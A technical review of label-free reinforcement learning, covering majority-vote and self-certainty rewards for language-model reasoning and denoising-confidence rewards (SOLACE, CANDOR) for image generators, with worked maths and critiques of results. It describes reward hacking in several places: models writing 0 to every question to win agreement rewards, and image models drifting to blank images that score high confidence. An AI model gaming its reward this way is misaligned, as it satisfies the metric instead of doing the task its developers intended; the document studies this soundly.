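A month after *TTRL*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) studied nearly the same method, which they called Self-Rewarded Training, in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They expected it to work as long as the majority answer was correct more often than the model's individual answers. That advantage shrinks during training, because a vote adds nothing once the model always gives the same answer to a question. In the most extreme case they observed, the model gave the same answer to every problem.

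A model can earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question, because all its outputs then agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 updates on science questions. Asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model calculated the right amount, 68.4 g, but wrote 0 as its final answer. Asked for the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again wrote 0. Both outputs earned the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that the accuracy of the majority answer also fell sharply in two Qwen3 models trained on MATH, so the problem is not specific to one model or subject.

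### How the vote reinforces itself

He and colleagues, whose study covers the widest range of intrinsic rewards, derived what a majority-vote reward does to a single question. Training looks for the model that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model, where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away. This problem has a known exact solution, in which the new probability of each output is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). Outputs with the voted answer have a reward of 1, so their probability grows by a factor of e^(1/β), while the factor for all other outputs is 1. Dividing by the total, so that the probabilities again add up to one, gives

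p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where p is the probability of the voted answer before the update and p′ its probability afterwards. Put differently, each round multiplies the odds of the voted answer by e^(1/β). Whether the answer is correct does not come into it.

Suppose β = 1 and the model's most frequent answer to a question is wrong. The model gives that answer with probability 0.40 and the right answer with probability 0.35. If each round of training reaches its optimum and the next round starts from there, the probabilities change as follows.

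| Round | Voted answer (wrong) | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

If the two starting values had been swapped, the same arithmetic would have raised accuracy from 40% to 93%, so the outcome depends on which value starts five points higher.

The theorem of He and colleagues generalises the example. It states that the probability of the voted answer converges to 1 and that the model ends up giving only the answer that won the first vote, under two assumptions:

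- the most frequent answer stays the same throughout training,
- every update raises its probability.

He and colleagues call this process sharpening because it concentrates probability on what the model already favoured. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had stated a similar result for majority voting a year earlier. He and colleagues also sketch an extension to any reward that is higher for more probable outputs. Self-certainty needs a separate argument because an improbable output can also have high self-certainty.

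The second assumption is not quite enough for the proof, because a probability can keep rising forever and still level off below 1. The proof therefore assumes that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to its optimum. In a check on four problems with 1,024 samples per vote, the winning answer to each problem never changed, and its probability rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 updates.

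Ordinary training uses much smaller votes, usually of eight samples. In the example above, the right answer would win a vote of eight about 44% of the time, assuming the remaining answers are scattered. The first few updates would then favor different answers, and chance would help decide which one gets ahead. The theorem describes what happens after one answer is ahead.

This result also depends on measuring the penalty from the current model. If it were measured from the original model, as is common in GRPO, the voted answer in the example would stay at 0.64 however long training continued. In practice, measuring from the original model offers little protection, because real penalties are far weaker than β = 1. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, which makes e^(1/β) about 70 billion, so even a single optimum gives the voted answer practically all of the probability. Consistent with this, He and colleagues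 found that adding a penalty of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 updates.

### Long training runs

For their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Each update used 64 problems with eight outputs per problem, and there was no penalty for moving away from the starting model. At first, training with the majority-vote reward matched or beat training with an answer key on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy on these tests fell.

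The same rise and fall occurred with four rewards based on token confidence, but each type of reward damaged the outputs in its own way:

| Reward | What happened to the outputs |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | slow loss of accuracy |
| Self-certainty | slow loss of accuracy |
| Probability of the whole output | ever shorter answers |
| Average log-probability per token | repetition |
| Low token entropy | repetition |

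Raw probability is known to favor shorter answers, and a model can easily raise an average over tokens by repeating itself, because repeated text is predictable. A majority vote depends only on the final answer, so the model gains nothing by padding or cutting its text. This is probably why the vote lasted longer than three of the other rewards.

He and colleagues then varied the settings to test whether poor tuning explained the collapse. Splitting each batch into 64 updates, so that most of them used outdated rewards, made the model collapse within 20 batches. Using more votes per problem also made it collapse sooner. Runs with 32 outputs per problem collapsed within 180 updates and runs with 16 within 220, while those with eight or fewer lasted for the whole pass through the data. More votes identify the model's most frequent answer more reliably, which helps if that answer is right but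 reinforces the mistake more consistently if it is wrong. When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after around 1,000 updates, or four passes. They conclude that the limit is fundamental. That goes a little beyond the evidence, since the longest run used only one small model, but no setting they tried avoided the decline on the full dataset.

To observe sharpening directly, He et al. trained the same model separately on each of 25 problems, for 100 passes each. These runs rewarded average log-probability, so they are evidence about sharpening in general and not about voting. The researchers checked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. In 22 cases, training made the model more certain of the answer it already had, right or wrong. In the other three, the answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right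 to wrong. The outcome depended on whether the output with the highest reward was usually correct.

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) provide a larger demonstration in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 375,000 newly generated arithmetic problems, whose answers it could not already have memorised, and sampled 16 answers to each test problem.

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) | At least one of 16 answers right (%) |
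|---|---|---|
| before training | 41.5 | 89.2 |
| answer key | 93.2 | 95.5 |
| majority vote | 57.4 | 60.2 |
| self-certainty | 60.4 | 61.5 |

Before training, the model could find the right answer to almost nine problems in ten, given enough attempts. Training with the answer key taught it to find those answers nearly every time. After majority-vote training, the two columns are within three points of each other, so the model's attempts at a problem were nearly always all correct or all incorrect. Its average accuracy rose 16 points, but it could no longer reach the right answer on nearly a third of the problems.

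### The number of training problems

A model can train on its own majority answers without collapsing if the set of problems is small. He et al. drew sets of 32 to 16,384 problems from the same collection and trained on each for 600 updates. Training always collapsed with sets of 512 or more problems, but not with sets of 32 or 128. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems three times, and the results for 32 and 512 were the same each time.

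Too much repetition cannot be the cause, since the 32-problem runs went through each problem 600 times and the 512-problem runs fewer than 40 times. He et al. suggest that a model can adapt to a few problems through small, local changes, while many problems force a change in its general behaviour. In support, they found that the model trained on 512 problems had moved twice as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as the one trained on 32. This describes the difference more than it explains it. In practice, training on a small test set is relatively safe, and a run on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 improved accuracy there and on AIME 2024 without collapse. TTRL's success on similarly small sets is therefore not evidence that the method would work on a large training set.

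Rewarding agreement with a wrong majority answer can still improve accuracy. When He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its most frequent answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes, its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 went up. During training, the vote was right on one or two of the problems at a few early updates and on none after the hundredth. Shao and colleagues similarly got a 24-point gain from rewarding wrong labels. Both gains may have occurred because outputs that agree on a wrong answer are at least complete and properly formatted.

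He and colleagues prefer another explanation, that sharpening on one problem carries over to others where the model's confident answers are more often right. To test it, they ran training on six problems separately, each with a highest-reward output that was mostly wrong, and two unseen problems went from wrong to right each time. But those were the same two problems that had gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so they were evidently close to changing already, and almost any sharpening might have been enough. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still describes it as unsettled when training without labels works.

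### What the single-problem theorem leaves out

The theorem treats each problem separately, so the number of problems should make no difference. If the model settled on its initial majority answer to every problem, its accuracy on the training problems would equal the share of those answers that were correct. In real training, accuracy can end up higher or much lower than that.

Zuo and colleagues raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC to more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial vote. In the experiments of He and colleagues, however, training could collapse until under 1% of rewards matched the answer key. That can happen only if the model gives wrong answers even to problems where the first vote was right. The winner of the vote must have changed on those problems, which breaks the theorem's first assumption. The effects of training on one problem must therefore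 carry over to others.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposed in October 2026 that the link is a shared direction in the space of the model's parameters, meaning a change that moves the answers to all problems the same way. A tendency to write 0 would be one example. In Ding's simplest version there are N problems, each with two possible answers, A and B. The log-odds of answer A to problem i are

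z_i = u_i + λv,

where u_i affects only problem i, v affects all of them, and λ is the strength of the shared effect. With three samples per vote, the average push that training gives a problem towards A is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

where p is the probability of A. A positive F is a push towards A and a negative one a push towards B. The shared parameter v receives the average of the pushes from all problems.

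Suppose half of the problems lean towards A and half lean equally strongly towards B, so their pushes on v cancel. Then suppose a chance event shifts all of the problems slightly towards A.

| Probability of the preferred answer | Push from problems leaning to A | Push from problems leaning to B | Effect on v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 for both halves | +0.048 | −0.048 | none |
| after a nudge, 0.62 and 0.58 | +0.057 | −0.039 | further towards A |
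| 0.90 for both halves | +0.072 | −0.072 | none |
| after a nudge, 0.91 and 0.89 | +0.067 | −0.076 | back towards B |

Rewarding the majority answer makes the model more likely to give it. This effect strengthens as the answer's probability rises, peaks at about 0.79, and then fades as the probability approaches 1.

Whether the model collapses thus depends on a race. Each problem has to become confident before the shared parameter has moved far enough to change its answer. With N problems, each one gets only 1/N of the training signal for its own parameter, so more problems take longer to become confident. The shared parameter collects signal from all of them and grows at a speed that does not depend on N. Above a critical number of problems, it wins:

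N_c ≈ 2.6 / (λ² × ln(F_max / F_start)).

F_max is the push at the turning point, about 0.096, and F_start is the push at the probability where the problems begin. The constant 2.6 comes from simulations. With λ = 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.62, the formula gives roughly 510 problems, and the simulations gave 536. The resemblance to the threshold in He and colleagues' experiments is a coincidence, because nobody has measured λ in a language model.

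Ding tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. Given six digits, it had to decide whether the first three added up to more than the last three. As with language models, training on votes collapsed more often when there were more problems and when the network started out less confident. Ding then removed the shared direction by running the network on each input and on a copy with the two halves swapped, then subtracting one result from the other, which cancels any shift common to all inputs. The altered network never collapsed. Collapse returned when Ding added a shared parameter back in, and nearly every run failed when that parameter was strong enough. This is good evidence that the shared direction causes collapse, at least in a small network.

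The theory's quantitative predictions did less well there. Those based on the untrained network matched the outcome in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. The formula implied no risk of collapse for one network, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The errors arise partly because the theory treats the connections between problems as fixed, when they change during training. Ding did not test any pretrained language model.

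In Ding's simulations, larger votes raised the critical number of problems, which should make training somewhat safer, but larger votes led to collapse sooner in the earlier experiments by He and colleagues. Both findings may be right, because the first concerns the threshold for collapse and the second its speed.

Ding tested a remedy based on the theory by adding a bonus for keeping answers balanced between A and B across problems. The small network stopped giving the same answer to every problem, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it adopted another rule unrelated to the task. So the shared direction explains why models converge on a single answer better than it explains why they lose accuracy in general.

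### Collapse as a test of the starting model

Models differ greatly in how long they can train this way before collapsing. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, almost all rewards were wrong after 200 updates, while for a related model already trained on worked-out reasoning, more than 80% stayed correct throughout. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 updates. He et al. propose measuring this with the "model collapse step", the number of batches after which fewer than 1% of rewards match the answer key. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary training with labels. The collapse step predicted these gains at least as well as the usual measure, how often a model finds the right answer in 256 attempts. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, measuring it took less than a fifth of the computation of labelled training.

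With those settings, three of the models collapsed after 14 to 22 batches and the other four after 112 to 195. The correlation could therefore come mostly from one difference between the two groups, such as model family. The measure is also defined by comparing rewards with an answer key, although He et al. describe it as label-free. Someone without a key would need another sign of collapse.

### Confident mistakes

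In the worked example, the rewards become less accurate as training makes the model more confident in its wrong answer. Tan and colleagues measure this by the share of rewards that differ from what an answer key would give. That share is zero when the majority answer is right. When the majority answer is wrong, the share is m + t, because every output with that answer (m) gets a reward it should not get and every correct output (t) misses one it should get. In the example, the share is 0.75 at the start and 0.85, 0.93 and 0.97 after the three rounds.

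This reward can be softened by giving each output its answer's share of the votes, so that the wrong answer gets 0.40 and the right one 0.35. The average error of the rewards drops from 0.75 to about 0.39. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on the same 17,000 problems that He and colleagues used, averaged 27.1% on six mathematics tests with vote shares, compared with 33.0% with the plain vote. The wrong answer still gets a higher reward than the right one, and GRPO responds to how the rewards compare with each other.

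Tan and colleagues next asked which of the vote's errors do the most damage. On the arithmetic problems, they used the answer key to correct some of these errors during training and left the rest.

| Rewards corrected | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 57.6 |
| 10% of undeserved rewards | 66.6 |
| 30% of undeserved rewards | 75.4 |
| 50% of undeserved rewards | 83.1 |
| all undeserved rewards | 96.0 |
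| all missed rewards | 74.8 |

Removing less than a third of the undeserved rewards helped as much as restoring every missed one. This is partly because undeserved rewards outnumber missed ones, since the voted answer is by definition at least as common as the right one. But in a separate experiment, Tan and colleagues held the total error constant and varied only whether the errors were undeserved or missed rewards, and undeserved rewards again did more harm.

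The run with all undeserved rewards removed deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. If the vote is wrong and no output gets an undeserved reward, every output to that problem scores 0, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from it. The model therefore learned only from problems where its vote was right, and it reached 96.0%, about as good as training with the full answer key. This required a way to identify wrong votes, but nobody had to supply the correct answers.

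Tan and colleagues try to approximate this without labels by having several models vote together. The models start out identical but train on different parts of the data, so they come to make different mistakes, and the vote has less influence when they disagree. With four models, accuracy on the arithmetic problems rose to 71.5%, compared with 57.4% for a single model's vote, but remained far below the 93.2% reached with an answer key. On the six mathematics tests, two models reached 37.5%, close to the 38.9% with an answer key. The vote would still miss a mistake that all the models share.

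In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the vote's errors into two kinds. Some come from small samples, as when eight outputs happen to favour an answer that the model does not usually give. More samples reduce these errors, and the researchers' method gives less weight to problems where the vote is unreliable. Other errors occur because the model's most frequent answer is wrong, and the researchers conclude that detecting these in general requires information from outside the model.

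## An image generator rewarded for denoising its own images well

Kim and Cho's *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026) introduces SOLACE, a method that measures an image model's confidence by how accurately it recovers noise added to its own images. This accuracy is the only reward used in training. It can be measured even though images have no final answer to vote on and many image models produce no token probabilities. Kim and Cho tested SOLACE mainly on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model with 2.5 billion parameters.

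### From noise to an image

Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses rectified flow, a form of flow matching. It works on a latent, a compressed grid of numbers that a separate decoder turns into pixels. In training, developers blend the latent x₀ of a real picture with random noise x₁ of the same size:

x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁.

At t = 0 the blend is the picture, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the blend, the value of t and a caption, and learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀, which points from the picture to the noise.

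To make a new picture, the program starts at t = 1 and repeatedly moves the latent a small distance Δ against the predicted velocity v, until t = 0:

x_{t−Δ} = x_t − Δ × v.

The model normally takes 40 steps. One step would not be enough. Pure noise could have come from any picture, so the first prediction points towards a blurry average of everything that fits the description. As the latent takes shape, fewer pictures fit it and the predictions become more specific.

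Most such models also use guidance, which strengthens the influence of the description. At each step the network makes one prediction with the description and one with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference:

v = v_empty + s × (v_prompt − v_empty).

With s = 1, this is the ordinary prediction for the description. Kim and Cho use 4.5 in training and 7 in testing. When Lee and colleagues raised s from 4.5 to 7 on the original model, its score for drawing requested text rose from 0.58 to 0.63, but values above 9 made the images worse on most measures.

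The starting noise and the prompt fully determine the image (*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, 2026). This is a problem for GRPO, which needs outputs that vary by chance and have known probabilities. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solves it by adding fresh noise at every step and correcting the velocity to keep the overall distribution of images the same. Each step is then a random draw from a known bell curve, and training can make that draw more or less probable. SOLACE uses Flow-GRPO with a different reward.

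### Scoring an image by its noise

For each task prompt, the model makes 16 images. The program then scores each finished latent z as follows:

1. It draws random noise ε and blends it with the latent, which gives z_t = (1 − t) z + t ε.
2. The model predicts the velocity v̂ of the blend, given the same prompt but without guidance.
3. The true velocity is ε − z, so adding z to the prediction gives an estimate of the noise, ε̂ = v̂ + z.
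4. The program averages the squared error of this estimate over eight noise samples, takes the negative logarithm, and averages the result over several noise levels.

With K for the number of noise samples, d for the number of values in the latent and T for the set of noise levels, the formula is:

E_t = (1/(K d)) Σ_m ‖ε̂_m − ε_m‖²

confidence = (1/|T|) Σ_{t in T} −log(E_t + δ).

The constant δ, about a millionth, keeps the program from taking the logarithm of zero. The eight noise samples form four pairs of exact opposites, which makes the average less dependent on chance. In practice, the program also standardises the scores at each noise level across the batch before averaging them.

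Suppose a latent has two values, (0.8, −0.2), and the noise is (1.0, −0.6). At t = 0.5 the blend is (0.9, −0.4) and the true velocity is (0.2, −0.4). If the model predicts a velocity of (0.8, −0.2), adding it to the latent gives a noise estimate of (1.6, −0.4). The errors are 0.6 and 0.2, so the mean squared error is 0.20. If the opposite noise gives an error of 0.40, the average is 0.30 and the score at this noise level is −log 0.30 = 1.20. If the average error at a second noise level is 0.45, the score there is 0.80, and the image's confidence is the average of the two scores, 1.00. Because of the logarithm, halving the average error at either level would raise the confidence by the same amount, 0.35.

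Step 3 gives the model no extra knowledge, because the program adds the same z that it subtracts in the true velocity. The error is therefore the one that the model's original training minimised on real pictures, now measured on a picture of its own. It also has a simple meaning. Each predicted velocity implies a guess at the clean picture, ẑ = z_t − t v̂, and

ε̂ − ε = (z − ẑ) / t.

An image scores high if the model can guess it well from a noisy version. Kim and Cho hypothesize that a model trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures will do this best for images that look real and match the prompt. But an image can also be easy to guess because there is little in it.

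### Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

Kim and Cho trained a small set of added parameters for 2,000 updates, which took about 30 hours on eight graphics processors. They took their prompts from a set of 20,000 that Liu and colleagues had generated with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Each prompt was for an image containing specific written words.

Two of the tests compare the image with explicit requirements. GenEval uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects. The text-rendering test reads the words in the image and counts the character edits needed to correct them. The score is 1 minus the ratio of that count to the length of the requested text. CLIPScore measures how well the image and description match, and the other scores come from models that predict aesthetic or human preferences.

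| Measure | Medium, before | Medium, after SOLACE | Large, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Text rendering | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| CLIPScore | 0.282 | 0.288 | 0.289 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.36 | 5.39 | 5.50 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 22.41 | 22.91 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.279 | 0.278 | 0.288 |
| ImageReward | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.08 | 3.11 | 3.25 |

On the first three measures, the Medium model almost caught up with a version more than three times its size. It closed only 12% to 25% of the gap on PickScore, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, and its HPSv2.1 score fell slightly.

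The difference was clearer in people's judgments than in the preference models' scores. In the first version of the user study, 20 participants gave about 1,800 responses to pairs of images. Depending on the question and the set of prompts, 41% to 59% of responses favoured the trained model and 14% to 27% favoured the original. The published version reports the same overall result with 40 participants and about 3,600 responses.

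Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 on GenEval and 0.92 on text rendering in separate runs that rewarded the tested skill directly. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists 0.97 as the highest GenEval score for this base model. SOLACE thus achieved about a fifth of the improvement possible with external rewards.

A gain of 0.06 on GenEval is also no larger than the range of scores measured for the original model. Liu and colleagues measured 0.63, Kim and Cho 0.65, and Lee and colleagues 0.69. Lee and colleagues also found that the released SOLACE model scored about the same as the original.

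The text-rendering gain depends on several details of the method, as Kim and Cho found by changing one at a time:

| Change | GenEval | Text rendering |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 4 noise samples instead of 8 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 16 noise samples | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| guidance used in scoring | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| original model, kept fixed, does the scoring | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| separate reward for each denoising step | 0.67 | 0.60 |
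| no penalty for low-confidence images | 0.69 | 0.62 |

The last four changes removed nearly all of the improvement in text. Kim and Cho have reasons for their choices; for example, scoring with guidance would measure the guided mixture instead of the model itself. But the tables contain no repeated runs or error bars, and if these same tests guided the choice of settings, 0.67 partly reflects picking the best run. Unlike in Intuitor, a fixed scorer did not lead to severe reward hacking here, though it did not improve text.

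### Other models, video and external rewards

Kim and Cho applied SOLACE to three more image models. FLUX.1-Dev also uses flow matching, while SDXL is an older kind of diffusion model.

| Model | GenEval | Text rendering | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.51 → 0.58 | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.65 |
| FLUX.1-Dev | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| SDXL | 0.23 → 0.25 | 0.13 → 0.14 | 0.67 → 0.70 |

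Text rendering improved in all three, but two of the starting scores on GenEval are suspiciously low. Kim and Cho list the Large model at 0.71 and SDXL at 0.55 in their main results, and Lee and colleagues got 0.70 and 0.54 with the recommended settings. The trained Large model thus scores well below what the original can reach. As with the Qwen models in mathematics, some of the gain may come from making up for poor test conditions.

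SOLACE's effect also depends on image resolution. When Kim and Cho tested the Medium model at 1024 × 1024 pixels instead of 512 × 512, SOLACE still raised GenEval from 0.65 to 0.71 and text rendering from 0.57 to 0.64, but ImageReward fell from 1.15 to 1.00. The changes were slight for Wan2.1, a small video model. Subject consistency and background consistency each rose by 0.01 and the amount of motion rose by 0.04, while aesthetic quality fell by 0.01.

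SOLACE can also come after training on an external reward. Kim and Cho started from three versions of the Medium model, each already trained with Flow-GRPO on a different reward.

| First reward | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.95 → 0.92 | 0.65 → 0.71 | 22.51 → 22.50 |
| Text rendering | 0.67 → 0.72 | 0.92 → 0.89 | 22.41 → 22.45 |
| PickScore | 0.54 → 0.77 | 0.68 → 0.70 | 23.50 → 22.73 |

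In each case the model lost some of the skill it had been trained for and improved on the other check or checks. Kim and Cho conclude that SOLACE reduces reward hacking. The third row is their most striking example, since training on PickScore had apparently damaged the model's ability to place the right objects. But the model also lost two-thirds of its PickScore gain, which is more than the mild loss they describe. The starting value of 0.54 is also doubtful, because the project's early web page gives 0.67 and Lee and colleagues measured 0.75 for the public PickScore-trained model.

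### Which task prompts worked best

SOLACE needs prompts but no labels. Kim and Cho compared three sources of prompts. The text-rendering prompts describe whole scenes, such as a hotel lobby with a sofa, a glass table, marble floors and a display that reads "Now Playing". The GenEval prompts are short and exact, such as "a photo of four surfboards". The PickScore prompts come from a collection of people's preferences between images, and range from "An attractive young woman petting a cat" to lists of dozens of keywords.

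| Training prompts | GenEval | Text rendering | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.65 | 0.61 | 5.36 | 22.34 | 0.84 |
| PickScore | 0.70 | 0.62 | 5.26 | 22.13 | 0.65 |
| GenEval | 0.71 | 0.62 | 5.32 | 22.35 | 0.80 |
| Text rendering | 0.71 | 0.67 | 5.39 | 22.41 | 0.87 |

Kim and Cho conclude in their supplement that confidence is most reliable when the prompt is explicit and descriptive. This is plausible, because a detailed prompt leaves less undecided, so how well the model guesses the image should depend more on whether the image fits the prompt. But the experiment measured what the models could do after training, not how reliable the score was. Even if the score ranked images equally well on all three prompt sets, training would still teach more about lettering where the prompts ask for it. A gain also doesn't show that the score carried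 information, because random rewards have improved some language models, and Kim and Cho report no run with a random reward.

The text-rendering prompts also had an advantage on the text-rendering test, because GPT-4o wrote both the training prompts and the test prompts for that task. This set's lead was clearest on that test. On GenEval, training on the three sets gave scores within 0.01 of each other. If vague prompts made confidence unreliable, the PickScore prompts should not have produced five-sixths of the best gain on GenEval.

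The similarity between training prompts and benchmark prompts doesn't explain all of the results, though. The GenEval training prompts presumably had an advantage on the GenEval benchmark, since Liu and colleagues generated them with the benchmark's own scripts, yet they did no better on it than the text-rendering prompts. The best support for Kim and Cho's conclusion comes from ImageReward, which they computed on a separate set of prompts. The ImageReward score rose slightly after training on text-rendering prompts, fell slightly with GenEval prompts, and fell a lot with PickScore prompts.

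Even so, "explicit and descriptive" covers several differences. "A photo of four surfboards" is explicit but hardly descriptive. One of the PickScore prompts is detailed, asking for a girl in a steampunk world with silver hair, a prosthetic arm and leg, blueprints, potions, a small cat, lamps and much else, but it has no sentences relating these things to each other. It is also long enough that the training software, which cuts prompts at 128 tokens, probably dropped the end. The three sets differ in length, structure and subject, and any of these could explain the results.

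Prompt length may also matter by itself. *i1* (2026) reports that image models trained on long captions are stronger overall but do poorly on short prompts, and that rewriting those prompts as longer ones helps. A long scene description might therefore work well because it resembles the captions the model learned from. *Lens* (2026) shows how to isolate the effect of a prompt's subject by running the same reinforcement learning on a full set of prompts and on a subset without requests for text.

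An experiment that separates these factors would write the same requirement in several ways:

| Requirement | Short sentence | Long description | Keyword list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four surfboards | A photo of four surfboards. | Four surfboards lean against a white fence at sunset, with wet sand in front of them. | four surfboards, white fence, sunset, wet sand |
| The word OPEN | A photo of a sign that reads OPEN. | A sign that reads OPEN hangs on a white fence at sunset, with wet sand below it. | sign, text OPEN, white fence, sunset, wet sand |

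The untrained model would make many images for hundreds of such prompts, and a checker would judge only the shared requirement. The within-prompt concordance would measure how well confidence ranks the images in each cell. If detail makes confidence reliable, concordance should be higher for the long descriptions and keyword lists than for the short sentences, in both rows. If sentence structure makes it reliable, concordance should be higher for the long descriptions than for the keyword lists, which contain the same details. A difference between the rows would suggest that the subject affects reliability. Training separate models on each cell, with several repetitions and a random reward for comparison, would show whether better ranking leads to larger gains.

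### Collapse into blank images

The easiest image to guess from a noisy version is a blank one. In some of Kim and Cho's runs, average confidence rose steeply and the model then produced blank or textureless images. They identify two triggers:

- **Training on too many denoising steps.** Kim and Cho train only on the last 60% of the steps, because the early ones, where the latent is mostly noise, are easier to exploit.
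- **Sampling without guidance.** They suggest that unguided sampling reduces variety and inflates confidence.

The paper's measurements complicate the second explanation, because images from the original model score lower without guidance than with it. Another possible explanation is that guidance, which amplifies whatever is specific to the prompt, makes it harder for the model to drift towards the same blank image for every prompt.

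Larger groups also made the model worse. With 32 images per prompt instead of 16, GenEval fell to 0.61, text rendering to 0.51 and ImageReward to 0.16, all below the original model. With groups of 8, GenEval was 0.70 and text rendering was 0.64. Kim and Cho point out that a batch holds 64 images, so groups of 32 leave room for only two prompts. The damage could also arise because a larger group shows more exactly which images have the highest confidence. Larger votes made language models collapse sooner in experiments by He and colleagues, perhaps for a similar reason. Running groups of 32 with four prompts per batch would help separate the two explanations.

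The remedies are to train only on late steps and to use guidance for sampling but not for scoring. The right cutoff varies by model, and FLUX.1-Dev was more stable with the last 50% of steps. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model was not enough by itself. Kim and Cho think it helps to know the reward's formula, because it shows what the degenerate solution looks like and where to block it. Their fixes make that solution harder to reach, but a blank image would still get a high score. At the recommended settings, training did not reduce variety. The average difference between 64 images generated from the same prompt went from 0.952 to 0.955, and CLIPScore on prompts with rare combinations of objects barely changed.

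Confidence is also linked to dullness in a different kind of image model. In *IRIS*, Chen, Ban and colleagues (2025) studied Janus-Pro, which generates images as a sequence of tokens and so allowed them to use self-certainty. Rewarding high self-certainty made its images plainer and more uniform. They therefore rewarded low self-certainty, and the 1-billion-parameter version improved by 13.3% on a test of composition. When they trained on external rewards instead, self-certainty rose in a language model solving mathematics problems but fell in the image model. They trained on only 553 prompts from GenEval and saw larger gains on short instructions than on long ones, which is evidence against the idea that an intrinsic reward needs dense descriptions. That may be specific to their method, in which the model first expands the prompt into a longer description.

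### Higher scores under better settings

Kim and Cho's direct evidence that confidence tracks quality comes from images that the same model made under three settings:

| Sampling steps | Guidance | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | off | 0.31 |
| 10 | on | 0.52 |
| 20 | on | 0.98 |

The images visibly improve from the first row to the last, and confidence rises with them. But GRPO only compares the 16 images in a group, which are all generated with 10 steps and guidance, the setting in the second row. The reward therefore has to be higher for the better images within that row, and the row averages don't show whether it is.

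Suppose each guided setting produces one image that fits the prompt and one that does not. With 10 steps, the image that fits scores 0.48 and the other scores 0.55. With 20 steps, they score 0.94 and 1.01. The averages are 0.52 and 0.98, as in the table, even though the image that does not fit scores higher at both settings. The same problem arises with easy and hard questions.

The score may also respond more to sampling settings than to whether the image matches the prompt. Sampling with too few steps leaves blur and other flaws all over the image, which make it unlike the training pictures and therefore harder for the model to denoise. But if the prompt asks for four surfboards and the image shows five, the extra one looks as natural as the rest, and the model may denoise it just as well.

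## Whether denoising confidence ranks images of the same prompt correctly

Lee and colleagues compared images made for the same prompt under the same settings, a comparison missing from SOLACE's evidence. Denoising confidence was about as accurate as chance at picking the image that fit the prompt, and it mostly measured how simple an image was. They proposed a replacement called CANDOR, which compares the model's denoising error with and without the prompt and does better than chance.

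### Testing the score where GRPO uses it

Lee and colleagues used the 553 GenEval prompts and 1,018 text-rendering prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium made 16 images per prompt with the sampler used in training, and the program scored them as it would during training. The official checker graded the GenEval images as right or wrong and the text-rendering images on a scale.

Within-prompt concordance counts only pairs with different grades. If four of the 16 images are right, 48 pairs count.

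The measure of visual complexity was each image's file size as a PNG. PNG compresses images without losing information, so a picture of a blank wall makes a much smaller file than one of a crowded street.

| Measured among images for the same prompt | GenEval | Text rendering |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of confidence with file size | −0.75 | −0.74 |
| Correlation of confidence with the same score computed without the prompt | 0.999 | 0.999 |
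| Concordance of confidence with correctness | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Concordance of file size with correctness | 0.53 | 0.50 |

File size is almost unrelated to correctness (last row), so simple images are not more often right, and a preference for them could do harm.

The correlation of 0.999 is the more damaging result because it means the prompt makes almost no difference to the ranking. Kim and Cho include the prompt when computing confidence, which they expected to reduce the risk of rewarding images that ignore it. In a separate check, the original model's average log error was −0.9834 without the prompt and −1.0035 with it, so the prompt reduced the error by only about 2%. This is probably because a partly noised image still shows most of its content, so the prompt adds little information.

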